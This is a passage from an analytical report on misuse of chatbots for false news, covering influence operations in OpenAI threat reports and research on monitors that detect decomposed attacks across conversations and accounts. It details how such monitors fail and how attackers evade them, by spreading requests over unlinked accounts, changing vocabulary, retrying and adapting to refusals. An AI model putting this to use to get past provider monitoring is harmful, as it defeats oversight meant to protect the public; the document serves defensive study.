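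This is the clearest of the 2026 cases of a model's editing helping to get propaganda published. But neither Antoniuk nor NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says who wrote the first drafts, or that the drafts started out harmless.

The other October case was a Russian operation aimed at Latin America. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, but they also had it create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread far enough that officials denied them. If ChatGPT would write a fake leak, the operators had little need to request a harmless document and alter it, though the accounts don't include the wording of their requests.

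### What these reports leave out

None of these cases involves somebody getting a harmless story from a model and then editing misleading claims into it. OpenAI would have trouble noticing this, though, so people may still be doing it.

OpenAI's investigators often connect ChatGPT to a published text by finding the same words online. That method might well work on the forged footbridge notice, which shares 38 of its 40 words with the Marrowby story. But an investigator would first need a reason to search for a harmless item about an invented town. If the forger made the edit in a word processor, nothing in the account's history would provide that reason. The edited articles in "No Bell" were found because the account was already under investigation after a lead from Meta.

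Operators who tell ChatGPT what they are doing are also easier to catch. The law-enforcement user, the groups in the June report and both October operations all used ChatGPT for internal reports. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this sort of shortcut helped get the Russians caught. A forger who splits the task carefully and keeps no records in the chatbot is less likely to appear in a threat report, so the published cases probably don't show how common the method is.

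A provider also sees only what happens on its own service. The "No Bell" user asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini, and also had ChatGPT modify a picture that Gemini had apparently made. The record of the picture being generated would have been with Google, while OpenAI would have had the record of the changes.

The internal documents may also be unreliable, because people who report to a boss have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI found that the Russian operatives had taken credit for events they didn't cause. *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, an OpenAI newsletter about the law-enforcement case, acknowledges that the company couldn't verify every claim in that user's reports. OpenAI isn't a neutral observer either, since it chooses which cases to publish, and the June report concerns criticism of its own industry and false claims about its own product.

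### Is the writing the hard part?

Even if propagandists could easily make this attack work, it might not gain them much. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI increases output and improves translation but doesn't solve the main problem, which is distribution. Somebody still has to put the text in front of people in a way that seems credible. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported "no significant audience increase due to our services" for the operations the company had stopped.

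One of the February 2026 cases comes close to a natural experiment. The operation, which OpenAI calls "Fish Food", had links to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. A user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Views differed proportionally more than followers did, but the order is what one would expect if account size mattered most.

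This is good evidence that the writing didn't determine which tweet did well. It can't show how much ChatGPT contributed, because all six tweets came from ChatGPT. Measuring that would require comparing them with posts written by a person on the same accounts. View counts also don't measure whether readers believed the tweets.

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity that stays on one platform without spreading) to 6. Its ratings for 2026 suggest that where a text appears matters a lot.

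| Operation | Where the material appeared | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two groups in the June report | X | Little or no visible engagement with most posts | 1 |
| Burke Institute | Several social networks, including Telegram | Few views for typical posts; 10,000–20,000 followers for most of its Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| "Fish Food" | X and Telegram | From 57 to over 150,000 views within one batch | High 3 |
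| "Trolling Stone" | Facebook pages and Argentinian news sites | A few hundred followers for a typical page | Low 4 |
| "No Bell" | Facebook pages and African news sites | About 3,000 followers for the largest page named | Low 4 |

The two operations with the highest ratings had small social media followings but earned their ratings by getting articles onto established news sites. In October, OpenAI also found that campaigns that placed stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

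That complicates the argument about distribution, because an article usually has to get past an editor first, and a model can help with that by making the article read well. Linvill thinks this happened in the Iranian case. He told NPR that "AI was valuable to them above and beyond just being a shortcut", since the language seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to achieve this a few years ago. The Jerusalem Post (2026) likewise reports OpenAI's view that AI gave such operators more fluency and editorial ability, as well as greater scale and efficiency.

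The scale of the Iranian operation was modest. Nearly 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026 comes to six or seven a month, or about one for each invented journalist. A small team could write that many. The operators may have lacked good English, which a model could supply, but not every placement required good English. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of *Daily Kos*, an American news site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication.

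The most far-reaching incident OpenAI had found depended more on impersonation than on prose. The Russian operatives reported that they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. Overall, OpenAI judged that the two October operations resembled complex ones from before AI but "used AI to make some of the workflows easier".

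Better writing persuades more people when a post has a larger audience, so neither writing nor distribution matters more in general. Suppose better prose persuades an extra 10 of every 100 people who see a post, a figure invented for illustration. It would win over about six more people at 57 views and 15,000 more at 150,000 views. Better text therefore helps most when the writer already has an audience. It helps very little in an operation like the one against Takaichi, in which the YouTube videos had at most four views each when OpenAI checked in late November. The user in that case reported that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments.

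OpenAI argues in its newsletter that focusing on low engagement misses the point, because the same user's documents describe a permanent organisation with hundreds of operators and thousands of accounts. Such an organisation can do harm without a single popular post, for example by harassing dissidents or getting their accounts suspended. But how dangerous it is doesn't tell us how much it gains from a language model, since its hundreds of staff can write posts themselves.

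### Other ways to get the text

All of this concerns how useful a model's writing is to an operator, regardless of how they get it. Generating a harmless story and then editing in misleading claims helps only if the operator has no easier way to get equally useful text.

Propagandists can also write a misleading story by hand, which may be the quickest way to produce something like a 40-word notice about a footbridge. Influence operations still rely heavily on people. Michigan Public reported that none of the operations in OpenAI's 2024 disclosure used only AI-generated content. The Russian operation of October 2026 ran a fake research centre that hired people in Latin America, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been their original research. Jones and colleagues' model of an attacker with limited abilities doesn't fit an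 operation like this very well.

Propagandists can also use an open-weight model, which has no provider to refuse the request. The law-enforcement user claimed that teams in their province had experimented with two Chinese open-weight language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but it had previously caught users in China who wanted to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT's refusal, and part of it used AI. One Pixiv account in the campaign posted five cartoons and labelled four of them as AI-generated, and they don't appear to have come from OpenAI's models.

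Yet many operators keep going back to ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't offer it in Russia or China, so operators there used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, even though OpenAI could read what they typed and close their accounts. The groups in the June report even used an American model to criticise American AI, and OpenAI says it can't tell why. The reason may be better English or habit. Hosted models still matter to propagandists, even though open-weight ones are available.

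The attack should therefore matter most to someone who needs long, polished articles in a foreign language, can get them in front of readers, and wants to make a claim that the best models refuse to write. The Iranian operators met the first two conditions. But they could apparently get ChatGPT to improve their articles as written, so they had no obvious reason to start with a harmless story.

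## Can a provider catch the attack by looking across conversations and accounts?

If the Tarnwick forger uses one company's model for both steps, that company receives both the Marrowby story and the later request to change the town and the date. A per-request check can't connect the two, but a monitor with memory stores earlier messages and evaluates new ones alongside them.

### How a monitor with memory works

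Such a monitor stores requests, sometimes with the answers. When a new request arrives, the monitor retrieves stored ones that seem related. A language model then reads the whole set and judges what the requests together are meant to achieve. Based on that judgment, the system allows the new request, blocks it, or refers it to a slower model or a human reviewer.

Within one conversation, the software can simply retrieve everything. Across thousands of conversations it has to search, and most designs do this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that software computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of how close two lists $u$ and $v$ are is the cosine of the angle between them,

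$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Finding the original would be easy in the footbridge case, because even a plain text search would match it to a pasted copy of the Marrowby story. Judging whether the history shows an attack is harder, because the council clerk's history would also contain a story about a new footbridge followed by a request for a different town and date.

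Most attacks in the research literature are hard to detect for the opposite reason. Their parts look unrelated, but their purpose is fairly plain once someone puts the parts side by side. This affects how much we can learn about false news from each of the following studies.

### Reading one conversation in order

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues tested the simplest kind of memory by having a language model judge each sequence of requests as it grew. They made the sequences by splitting harmful tasks for AI agents into harmless-looking requests, and had people check them. Mixing in unrelated innocent requests made the attacks harder to recognise.

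*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* retested their prompts, along with several other designs, on 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences from the same collection. The harmful sequences had three to thirteen requests each. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, wrote the agent's replies and simulated the results of its actions. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of the harmless sequences.

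When Gemma 4 was also the monitor, it caught 78% of the harmful conversations by reading only the agent's current message, and 96% by reading the whole conversation so far. In many conversations, the agent did something concretely harmful several requests before the one that completed the task, which is probably why the monitor did surprisingly well with only the current message. The Marrowby request contains no such early sign of harm.

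A 10% false alarm rate is also very high, at 200 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's newest weapons filter flags. When attacks are rare, nearly all the alarms at that rate would be false.

The benchmark also measures whether the first alarm comes in the useful period between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. The first alarm from the monitor that read everything fell in this period in only 17% of harmful conversations, mostly because it came too early. The best design, in which one model quoted suspicious passages and another scored them, reached 50%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers picked the thresholds on the test data.

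When the researchers inspected a sample of 21 early alarms, they found that many fell on preparatory steps that did no harm directly, and one came before the conversation contained anything harmful. In the footbridge case, the preparatory step is the Marrowby story, so a monitor that raised alarms this early would interrupt the teacher.

The monitors also flagged conversations in which the agent did nothing wrong. The researchers made versions of the conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful request. With most of the models tested, monitors designed to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these.

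### Following one account

A defence that remembers only the current conversation loses its record when the user opens a new chat. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested defences that track users across conversations. They generated 4,800 candidate questions from a set about dangerous knowledge and kept the ones that safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong, which left about 1%, including 50 on biology. A weak model then broke each question into innocent-looking ones for a stronger model to answer.

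The individual prompts contained little evidence of the attack. Llama Guard 3, a ready-made moderation classifier, had an AUROC of 60% on them, compared with 50% for random guessing and 71% for the same classifier on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised its scores to 76% and 89%, respectively.

The researchers next tried classifying users instead of individual prompts. Checking a user's most recent prompts worked when about half of an attacker's prompts were harmful, but not when the attacker had since sent so many innocent prompts that the harmful ones were no longer checked. A better version kept each user's 30 prompts with the highest suspicion scores, however old, and had a language model read them together. It needed little storage and one extra model call per request.

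Each simulated user had sent between 10 and 400 prompts. With Llama 3 70B, a large general-purpose model, as the judge, this memory raised the AUROC from 71% to 86%. With the specially trained Llama Guard, it raised the AUROC only from 76% to 79%. When most of an attacker's history was innocent, the false alarm rate still rose considerably for every classifier.

This design is unlikely to do much against the footbridge forger. The memory holds the prompts that look worst individually, and neither of the forger's requests looks bad. Thirty slightly odd questions about medicines or door locks would be enough to keep both requests out of the memory. A monitor for indirect generation would also have to store ordinary text, which means storing nearly everything.

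The design also depends on the provider being able to trace every request to one user.

### Searching everyone's history

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed searching a shared bank of past queries from all sessions. Ordinary embeddings aren't ideal for this because they group texts by topic, and queries on different topics can serve the same purpose. For example, somebody building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The researchers therefore trained a small embedding model to place queries with the same purpose close together.

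For a new query $q$, their system finds the set $\mathcal{N}_K(q)$ of the $K$ stored queries $q_j$ with the highest $\cos(f(q), f(q_j))$. A language model $G$ then guesses the task behind the whole set and labels it harmful or benign:

$$\hat{y} = G\big(q,\ \mathcal{N}_K(q)\big).$$

They tested it on 2,005 reworded queries from 334 tasks that the embedding model hadn't trained on. The table shows the results with five retrieved queries.

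| Model that judged the set | Queries from harmful tasks flagged (of 1,102) | Queries from innocent tasks flagged (of 903) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 843 (76%) | 81 (9.0%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 817 (74%) | 78 (8.6%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 793 (72%) | 130 (14.4%) |
| Qwen3 14B | 645 (59%) | 32 (3.5%) |

With only one retrieved query, Llama caught 50% of the harmful queries, so the extra context made a large difference. A larger judge, Qwen3 14B, wasn't better overall because it raised the fewest false alarms but missed the most attacks.

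In a real service, the related queries would be mixed in with other people's traffic. To imitate this, Liao and colleagues hid them among 50,000 queries from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The top search result still came from the right task 96% of the time. This fell to 77% when the researchers added just five similar-looking queries from other tasks for each search, so lookalikes hurt accuracy more than volume did. In the hardest test, the five embedding models they compared found the right task for 88–96% of innocent queries but only 51–62% of harmful ones.

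News stories have many lookalikes, since one bridge opening reads much like another. A pasted copy is a special case and much easier to find. (One of the goals in the paper's attack experiments is to create and distribute fake news, but the detection figures come from a different collection.)

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor meant to run on live traffic across many accounts. Regrouping all $N$ stored transcripts whenever a request arrives would take on the order of $N^2$ comparisons. Their monitor instead maintains a much smaller number of clusters (groups of similar transcripts) and compares each new request only with the centre of each cluster.

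1. An ordinary monitor gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The software computes an embedding $e$ and finds the cluster whose centre $c_j$ gives the largest product $\langle e, c_j \rangle$. If even that is too small, it starts a new cluster.
3. It adds the request and its score to the cluster's record.
4. If the score is high, or if the cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious entries from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious entries together and allows or refuses the request.

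The attacks were hacking exercises that one model had divided among several agents, each with its own conversation. The researchers hid them among innocent coding and web sessions. With ten innocent conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81–87% of the attacks and refused something in 2.4–3.1% of the innocent conversations. A comparable monitor without memory caught 75% with a false block rate of 2.7%.

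With a hundred innocent conversations for every harmful one, the figures were 66% with memory and 55% without, both at a false block rate of 1.47%. In a test with 272 harmful and 27,200 innocent conversations, that rate means interrupting about 400 innocent ones. Real attacks are presumably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. About 99% of requests took little longer than with the ordinary monitor.

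Six people then spent two months attacking the system with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that changing vocabulary could scatter one attack across several clusters, and that ambiguous entries stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers revised the design to reduce both problems but don't claim to have solved them. They also found that the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, while more text within a single conversation stopped helping after a few thousand tokens.

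The Marrowby story and the later edit would probably be grouped in the same cluster. But step 4 depends on suspicion scores, and both requests would score close to zero, so their combined score would not trigger an alarm.

### When nothing links the accounts

Sun and colleagues examine the case where an attacker uses several identities that the provider can't connect. They distinguish a "linkable group", the requests that the provider can tie together through an account, timing or other metadata, from an "access coalition", whoever ends up with the answers. For example, one person with three unconnected accounts is a single coalition spread over three linkable groups, while a family that shares a login is one group but may be several coalitions.

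If three accounts ask for pieces A, B and C of a harmful task, one person may be collecting all three, or three strangers may happen to want one each. The provider's records are the same in both cases, so any rule based on those records must treat both cases the same. Reading the model's answers or its internal activity doesn't help distinguish them, because both result from the same requests.

This puts a price on blocking. Imagine that the footbridge forgery needs two pieces from the provider, the story and the edit, and that on the same day 50 innocent people want an equivalent story and 20 want an equivalent edit. If nothing distinguishes the forger's requests, the cheapest sure way to stop the forgery is to refuse all 21 edits, 20 of them innocent. Stopping it half the time costs ten false blocks on average. In general, let $D$ be the number of innocent requests for the least-requested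 piece of each task, added up over all tasks, and let $B$ be the expected number of false blocks. Sun and colleagues prove that the lowest attack success rate a defender can guarantee across the tasks is

$$\text{ASR}^*(B) = \max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right\}.$$

If the attacker gets one attempt at each piece and tasks don't share pieces, better protection always means more false blocks, and a smarter classifier can't change that tradeoff.

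A provider can block the forger with little disruption to innocent users if those users belong to a recognisable group. Suppose all 20 innocent edits come from the council's press office, which has used the same account for years. The provider can refuse the first edit request from any unfamiliar account and allow the rest. The press office loses one request, on its first day, and the forger's new account gets nothing. If the 20 edits come from 20 new accounts instead, the same rule blocks all of them. The rule's usefulness therefore depends on how innocent users arrive, which the provider has only limited control over.

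To measure this, the researchers built 91 programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose. Commercial models refused all of them, and a local model with its refusals removed couldn't complete them alone. The tasks required 365 separate pieces of code, each of which the protected service would write if asked for it separately. The researchers also generated 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces and used the same tests to check that the resulting code did the same job.

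Stopping all the attacks meant blocking 1,998 innocent requests (17.5%) when every innocent user was new to the provider, but only 91 (0.8%), one per task, when the innocent requests for each piece came from one stable group. The requests were the same in both cases. Sun and colleagues also sampled random groupings between these extremes and found a median attack success rate of 80% with false blocks limited to 1%. Nobody outside the providers knows where real traffic falls in this range, and the providers may not know either.

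Even the favourable result depends on the attacker giving up after one refusal. Suppose users can make up to $R$ attempts at each piece, and the provider blocks a share $\beta$ of innocent requests. The largest share of innocent users it can then refuse at every attempt is

$$f = \frac{\beta}{\beta + R(1-\beta)}.$$

Sun and colleagues find that, if nobody can retry, the lowest achievable attack success rate is $1 - f/d$, or zero if that is negative. Here $f$ is the share of innocent requests the provider is willing to block, and $d$ is the share it would have to block to stop every attack. In the best grouping $d$ is 0.8%, so a 1% limit is enough to stop every attack at the first attempt. With two attempts, 37% of attacks succeed, and with sixteen, 92% do. To keep an attacker out, the provider has to refuse every retry, which also blocks innocent people who try again.

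An attacker also learns from each refusal which requests get through. In simulations, a program that adapted this way had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one that didn't adapt. The provider can't learn the same way, because it can't tell from a refusal whether the person was an attacker.

Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies that could wrongly block at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. For attackers who make one attempt, the table shows some of these policies and, in the last row, an idealised comparison.

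| Policy | Attack success rate | Matched innocent requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters of similar requests, adapted from Brown and colleagues (2026) | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of the history, judged with each new request | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Matching requests to a list of known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% (over the limit) |
| Exact record of the pieces released to each linkable group | 100% | 0% |
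| Exact record of the pieces released to all users together | 0% | 22.3% (over the limit) |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

Several of the defences were good at detecting what a request would provide, but not whether it would go to an attacker or an innocent user. Once the researchers removed a stray piece of template text from the innocent requests, every defence's scores separated them from the attackers' requests at close to chance.

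Brown and colleagues got very different results with a similar monitor, but their test also differed from the one in the second row. They mixed their attacks with coding and web sessions that were mostly unrelated to hacking, so some of their monitor's success may have come from recognising the subject. Sun and colleagues included innocent people who wanted exactly the same code, and set a tighter limit on false blocks. However, they tested an adaptation of the monitor, and its judge read only the first 400 characters of a request, so the original might have done better than the 100% figure suggests.

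### How much of this applies to false news

None of these detection experiments measures how often a monitor catches false news. They mostly concern hacking, biology or the actions of software agents, where a correct combined answer is dangerous regardless of outside facts. A monitor can recognise a hacking task once it has assembled the parts, but assembling both parts of the footbridge forgery produces a plausible notice about a bridge, and the text alone doesn't show whether the notice is true.

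Sun and colleagues' tasks also meet three conditions that a short news story often doesn't: the service refuses the direct request, the attacker's own model can't do the job, and the attacker needs more than one answer from the service. Many models will write false news on request, a small model can write 40 words about a bridge, and a forger who makes the edit by hand needs only one answer.

That last difference undermines even the idealised defence in the table's bottom row, in which the provider knows exactly who receives which answers. This knowledge stops the hacking attacks because only the attacker collects a full set. It wouldn't distinguish the teacher from the forger, because each would have collected one Marrowby story.

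False blocks are probably also a bigger problem for news. In the hacking tests, each piece had between 10 and 53 matching innocent requests. People ask chatbots to rework existing text so often that far more innocent requests would resemble the forger's edit. If the provider had to treat them all alike, $D$ would be far too large for blocking to make sense.

Account-level monitoring does, however, seem more promising against organised campaigns than against a single forger, although no published test has measured the difference. An account that moves one notice from Marrowby to Tarnwick is unremarkable. If an account moves the same invented story to 200 real towns, with a different date each time, an investigator could at least ask about the pattern.

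### What providers say they do

OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text, modifying code or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on their context. It says it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions" to avoid disrupting ordinary users. In the about 20 months to October 2025, the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks.

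Its case studies give examples of such patterns. Many accounts in one Korean-language cluster were active in the same narrow time windows, and each account was used for only one kind of task. In a Chinese-language case, the email address linked to at least one ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. OpenAI banned the accounts in both cases and shared identifying details with partners.

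The phishing address matters because the reports about it came from outside OpenAI. Sun and colleagues' limits apply to a provider that has only its own records of requests and metadata. Outside evidence can connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated, or show that someone has already misused an answer.

Anthropic has also identified a campaign after the fact by combining evidence from separate sessions. Brown and colleagues (2026) cite this campaign, in which attackers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty targets and split the work into small tasks that looked defensive.

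Investigations like these take time, so banning an account can disrupt a propaganda campaign that runs for months but does little about a false opening date that people will act on next week. Published case studies can't show how many operations the same methods missed or how many innocent accounts came under suspicion.

### Privacy and people who revise a lot

The unified benchmark's ethics statement calls a monitor a surveillance mechanism, which is fair. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their defence would require a provider to keep and search sensitive histories. They also acknowledge that this raises questions about consent, retention, access and auditing. They present the defence as a way to decide which cases deserve a closer look, not as a finished product.

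A provider can intrude less on users' privacy by keeping only suspicious material, as the 30-prompt memory does. This doesn't work for indirect generation, because the first request isn't suspicious. To have the Marrowby story on file when the edit arrives, the provider must also have kept everyone else's harmless stories. Catching each attack would therefore probably require more intrusion than it does for hacking or weapons, while a typical false notice does less harm. Business customers with zero data retention have already shown that they don't want their text kept.

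Some remedies rely on stronger evidence of who is asking instead of stored text. Sun and colleagues list payment, reputation, limits on the number of requests and reliable links between identities, and acknowledge that such measures reduce users' privacy and access. A person who has no payment card, or who has a good reason to stay anonymous, would lose more than most. Their list also includes privacy-preserving credentials, which could in principle let people prove something about themselves without revealing who they are.

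False blocks would also affect some users more than others. An editor who adapts one press release for newsletters in twelve towns would have twelve nearly identical stories in her account with different names and dates, which is presumably the pattern a monitor for this attack would look for. Novelists who move a plot from one town to another and translators who localise examples would have similar histories. Liao and colleagues warn that their system could combine unrelated past queries into an apparently harmful purpose, and this risk is greater for people who have many related drafts.

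Frequent users would notice refusals even at the average rate of 1.47% that Brown and colleagues measured. Someone who had 1,000 conversations in a year could expect a refusal in about 15 of them. Users may also lose more than a single answer, because the system in Brown and colleagues' 2025 design denies all further requests once it has flagged a user. Referral to a human reviewer would harm the newsletter editor much less, provided the reviewer could find out when the bridges open.

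### Which monitoring reaches which edit

For each of the four places where the forger might make the edit, the table shows what information each kind of monitoring would have, assuming the provider still has the earlier text.

| Where the edit happens | One conversation | One account | Several accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later in the same conversation | The story and the edit | The same, plus the user's other work | Little more, unless the forger is part of a larger campaign |
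| In a new conversation on the same account | The pasted story and the edit, but not the story's origin | Both conversations | Little more, with the same exception |
| With another account or provider | The pasted story and the edit, on the second account | One half of the task on each account | Both halves if one company has both accounts and can match them; otherwise only if companies share data |
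| In an open-weight model, a script or a text editor | The story only | The story only | The story only |

In the top two rows, a provider that already monitors accounts can connect the two halves fairly easily. It must still tell the forger from the council clerk, and a longer history helps with that only if it contains a sign of the user's purpose. In the third row, the shared wording might connect two accounts that have nothing else in common, but a match wouldn't prove that one person controls both. The second user might have copied the story after the first posted it somewhere.

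Monitoring can't detect the edit in the bottom row, but the provider's logs may be useful afterwards. If Tarnwick's council reported the forged notice, the provider could search its logs for the same wording and find the account that requested the Marrowby story. This would work only if the report arrived before the provider deleted those logs.

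## Can a model or filter recognise a misleading edit when asked to make one?

When the forger asks a chatbot to move the Marrowby story to Tarnwick and change the date to 10 May, the chatbot's answer is the finished forgery. The false date is on the provider's servers before any reader sees it, so the provider doesn't have to link accounts or guess what was changed in a word processor, though it still has to find out that the date is false.

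One option is an exchange classifier like Anthropic's, which reads the request and the answer together, though Anthropic has tested its classifier only on weapons. Software could also compare the story before and after the edit, pick out the new factual claims and look them up. The comparison and lookup use existing technology, but as checks on edit requests they are closer to proposals.

### Reading the request with the answer

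Cunningham and colleagues designed their exchange classifier partly to stop what they call reconstruction attacks. The attacker scatters a forbidden question through harmless-looking material, such as the functions of a computer program, and tells the model to reassemble and answer it. A filter that reads only the prompt may miss this, but the question often becomes recognisable once the model starts reassembling it.

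The footbridge edit has a similar form, since the answer combines a harmless story with a harmless-looking instruction. But the edited notice looks like any other notice about a bridge, whereas a question about weapons is recognisable once it has been reassembled. The classifier would have a better chance of catching an obviously false claim, such as that walking across the bridge cures colds.

Even that is untested. These classifiers learn from artificial examples based on a written set of rules. A provider could presumably write rules about false cures, but it couldn't write one for every fact that an edit might change, such as the date a bridge opened.

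One feature of Cunningham and colleagues' low-compute probe might carry over to misinformation. They trained it so that it can rate the start of an exchange as harmless even if later text makes the whole exchange harmful. A misinformation version could rate the Marrowby story as harmless and flag only the edit, so the teacher would not be flagged.

The forger also loses less of the model's ability than a jailbreaker does. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer, its score fell to 49% and 32.3%. The footbridge edit is in plain English, so the model can write both versions as well as it normally does.

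### Comparing the story before and after

Anyone who wants an edit has to supply a text or point to one, so the provider has a "before" version to work with. Let $C(x)$ be the set of factual claims in a text $x$. The claims that the edit introduces are

$$N = C(x_{\text{after}}) \setminus C(x_{\text{before}}),$$

which means everything the new version claims that the old one didn't. Fixing the spelling or shortening a sentence usually leaves $N$ empty, so the provider could let many editing requests through without checking anything else.

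A comparison of words finds two changes in the footbridge story. A comparison of claims finds five, because the name swap affects every sentence.

| New claim | Where to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnwick has a new footbridge | Council website | True |
| The bridge crosses the Orrin | Map | False: it crosses the Wend |
| It opens on 10 May | Council website | False: it opens on 3 May |
| The old bridge closed two years earlier | Old news reports | Probably false |
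| Ada Finch, 71, plans to be first across | Nowhere obvious | No record of her |

If the forger had started from an accurate story about Tarnwick and changed only the date, $N$ would contain a single claim. The comparison would save the most work in a case like this, especially if the article were long.

In the full example, the wrong river is the easiest mistake to confirm, but it isn't evidence of bad intent. The council clerk could easily make the same mistake and would be glad of a correction. The forger would be glad of one too, because if the model pointed out that Tarnwick's river is the Wend, the forger could fix the detail most likely to give the forgery away.

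The comparison also misses some misleading texts completely. If the pasted story is already false, like the passages that ChatGPT paraphrased for Chen and Shu, editing its style adds no new claims. And if an accurate article gives the original opening date and then says the council has postponed it, deleting the postponement makes the article misleading but leaves $N$ empty.

Software has been able to compare two versions of a document for decades, and language models can list the claims in a text. But Cunningham and colleagues' classifier has no step that combines these abilities, and their results do not show how many honest edits such a step would flag.

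### Looking up the new claims

Chatbots with web search can already do part of this. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of more than 600 test prompts about the US midterms, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Anthropic's examples are all questions, such as who the candidates are. Someone requesting an edit isn't asking for information, so these figures don't show how often a model would look up a date the user tells it to insert.

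Chatbots can do well against falsehoods that are already circulating. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports on a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. State propaganda attracts journalists and fact-checkers, so chatbots can often find a rebuttal, whereas the only source on Tarnwick's bridge may be one page on the council's website.

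The user can also supply false evidence with the edit, such as an invented letter from the builders about a week's delay. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, measured how much such evidence sways language models. They had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into false claims and write evidence for them. The same model then criticised and rewrote the evidence to remove conflicts with widely known facts. The tested models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

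GPT-5 gave the subtlest false claims an average score of 1.94 when it had no evidence and 3.91 when it had evidence that had gone through three rounds of this process. Across the models, belief in the false claims rose by an average of 93%. A model that checks the footbridge date only against the user's own letter could therefore do worse than one that doesn't check it at all.

Wan and colleagues reduced the effect by using another model to infer the intent behind the evidence and give a warning. That might help detect an elaborate fabrication, but a genuine letter about a delay would look much like the forged one, and the clerk may well have a genuine letter.

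Wei and colleagues describe attacks that insert false documents into the collections that fact-checking systems search, and others that reword a claim so that the system retrieves different evidence. Small local stories are probably easy targets for planted documents, because one false page could be half of what a search returns.

### Training a model to judge its own answer

A provider can also train the model itself to make this judgement. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the safe-completions training that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. It opens with two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks. An earlier model, o3, fully answered the neutrally worded request but refused the slightly more suspicious one. Its training had taught it to react to a request's apparent intent, although the information would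 be equally dangerous either way.

The new training scores the answer instead. One grading model gives it a safety score $s$ and another gives it a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

An answer can count as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it explains why the model can't and offers a useful alternative. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal that suggests an alternative.

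Invented scores show how this would work for false news. If the model writes that the bridge cures colds, it might score $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. If it declines and offers an accurate article about the benefits of walking, it might score $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favours the second answer.

The false date is different because the graders judge the prompt and the final answer, and neither contains the real date. The forgery could score 1 on both counts and earn the full reward. Even a grader that knew the date might treat the error as a minor violation and give it an $s$ of 0.7. Complying would then earn 0.7, still more than the 0.6 for a polite alternative. To discourage small lies, the graders need both the facts and a policy that treats small lies as more than minor violations.

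Yuan and colleagues tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with an unclear purpose and 10 points on malicious ones. These two models differed in many ways besides their safety training. In a more controlled comparison, the new training improved safety on requests with an unclear purpose. On malicious requests, safety stayed about the same, but the safe answers were much more helpful. The harm categories were illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, and did not include misinformation.

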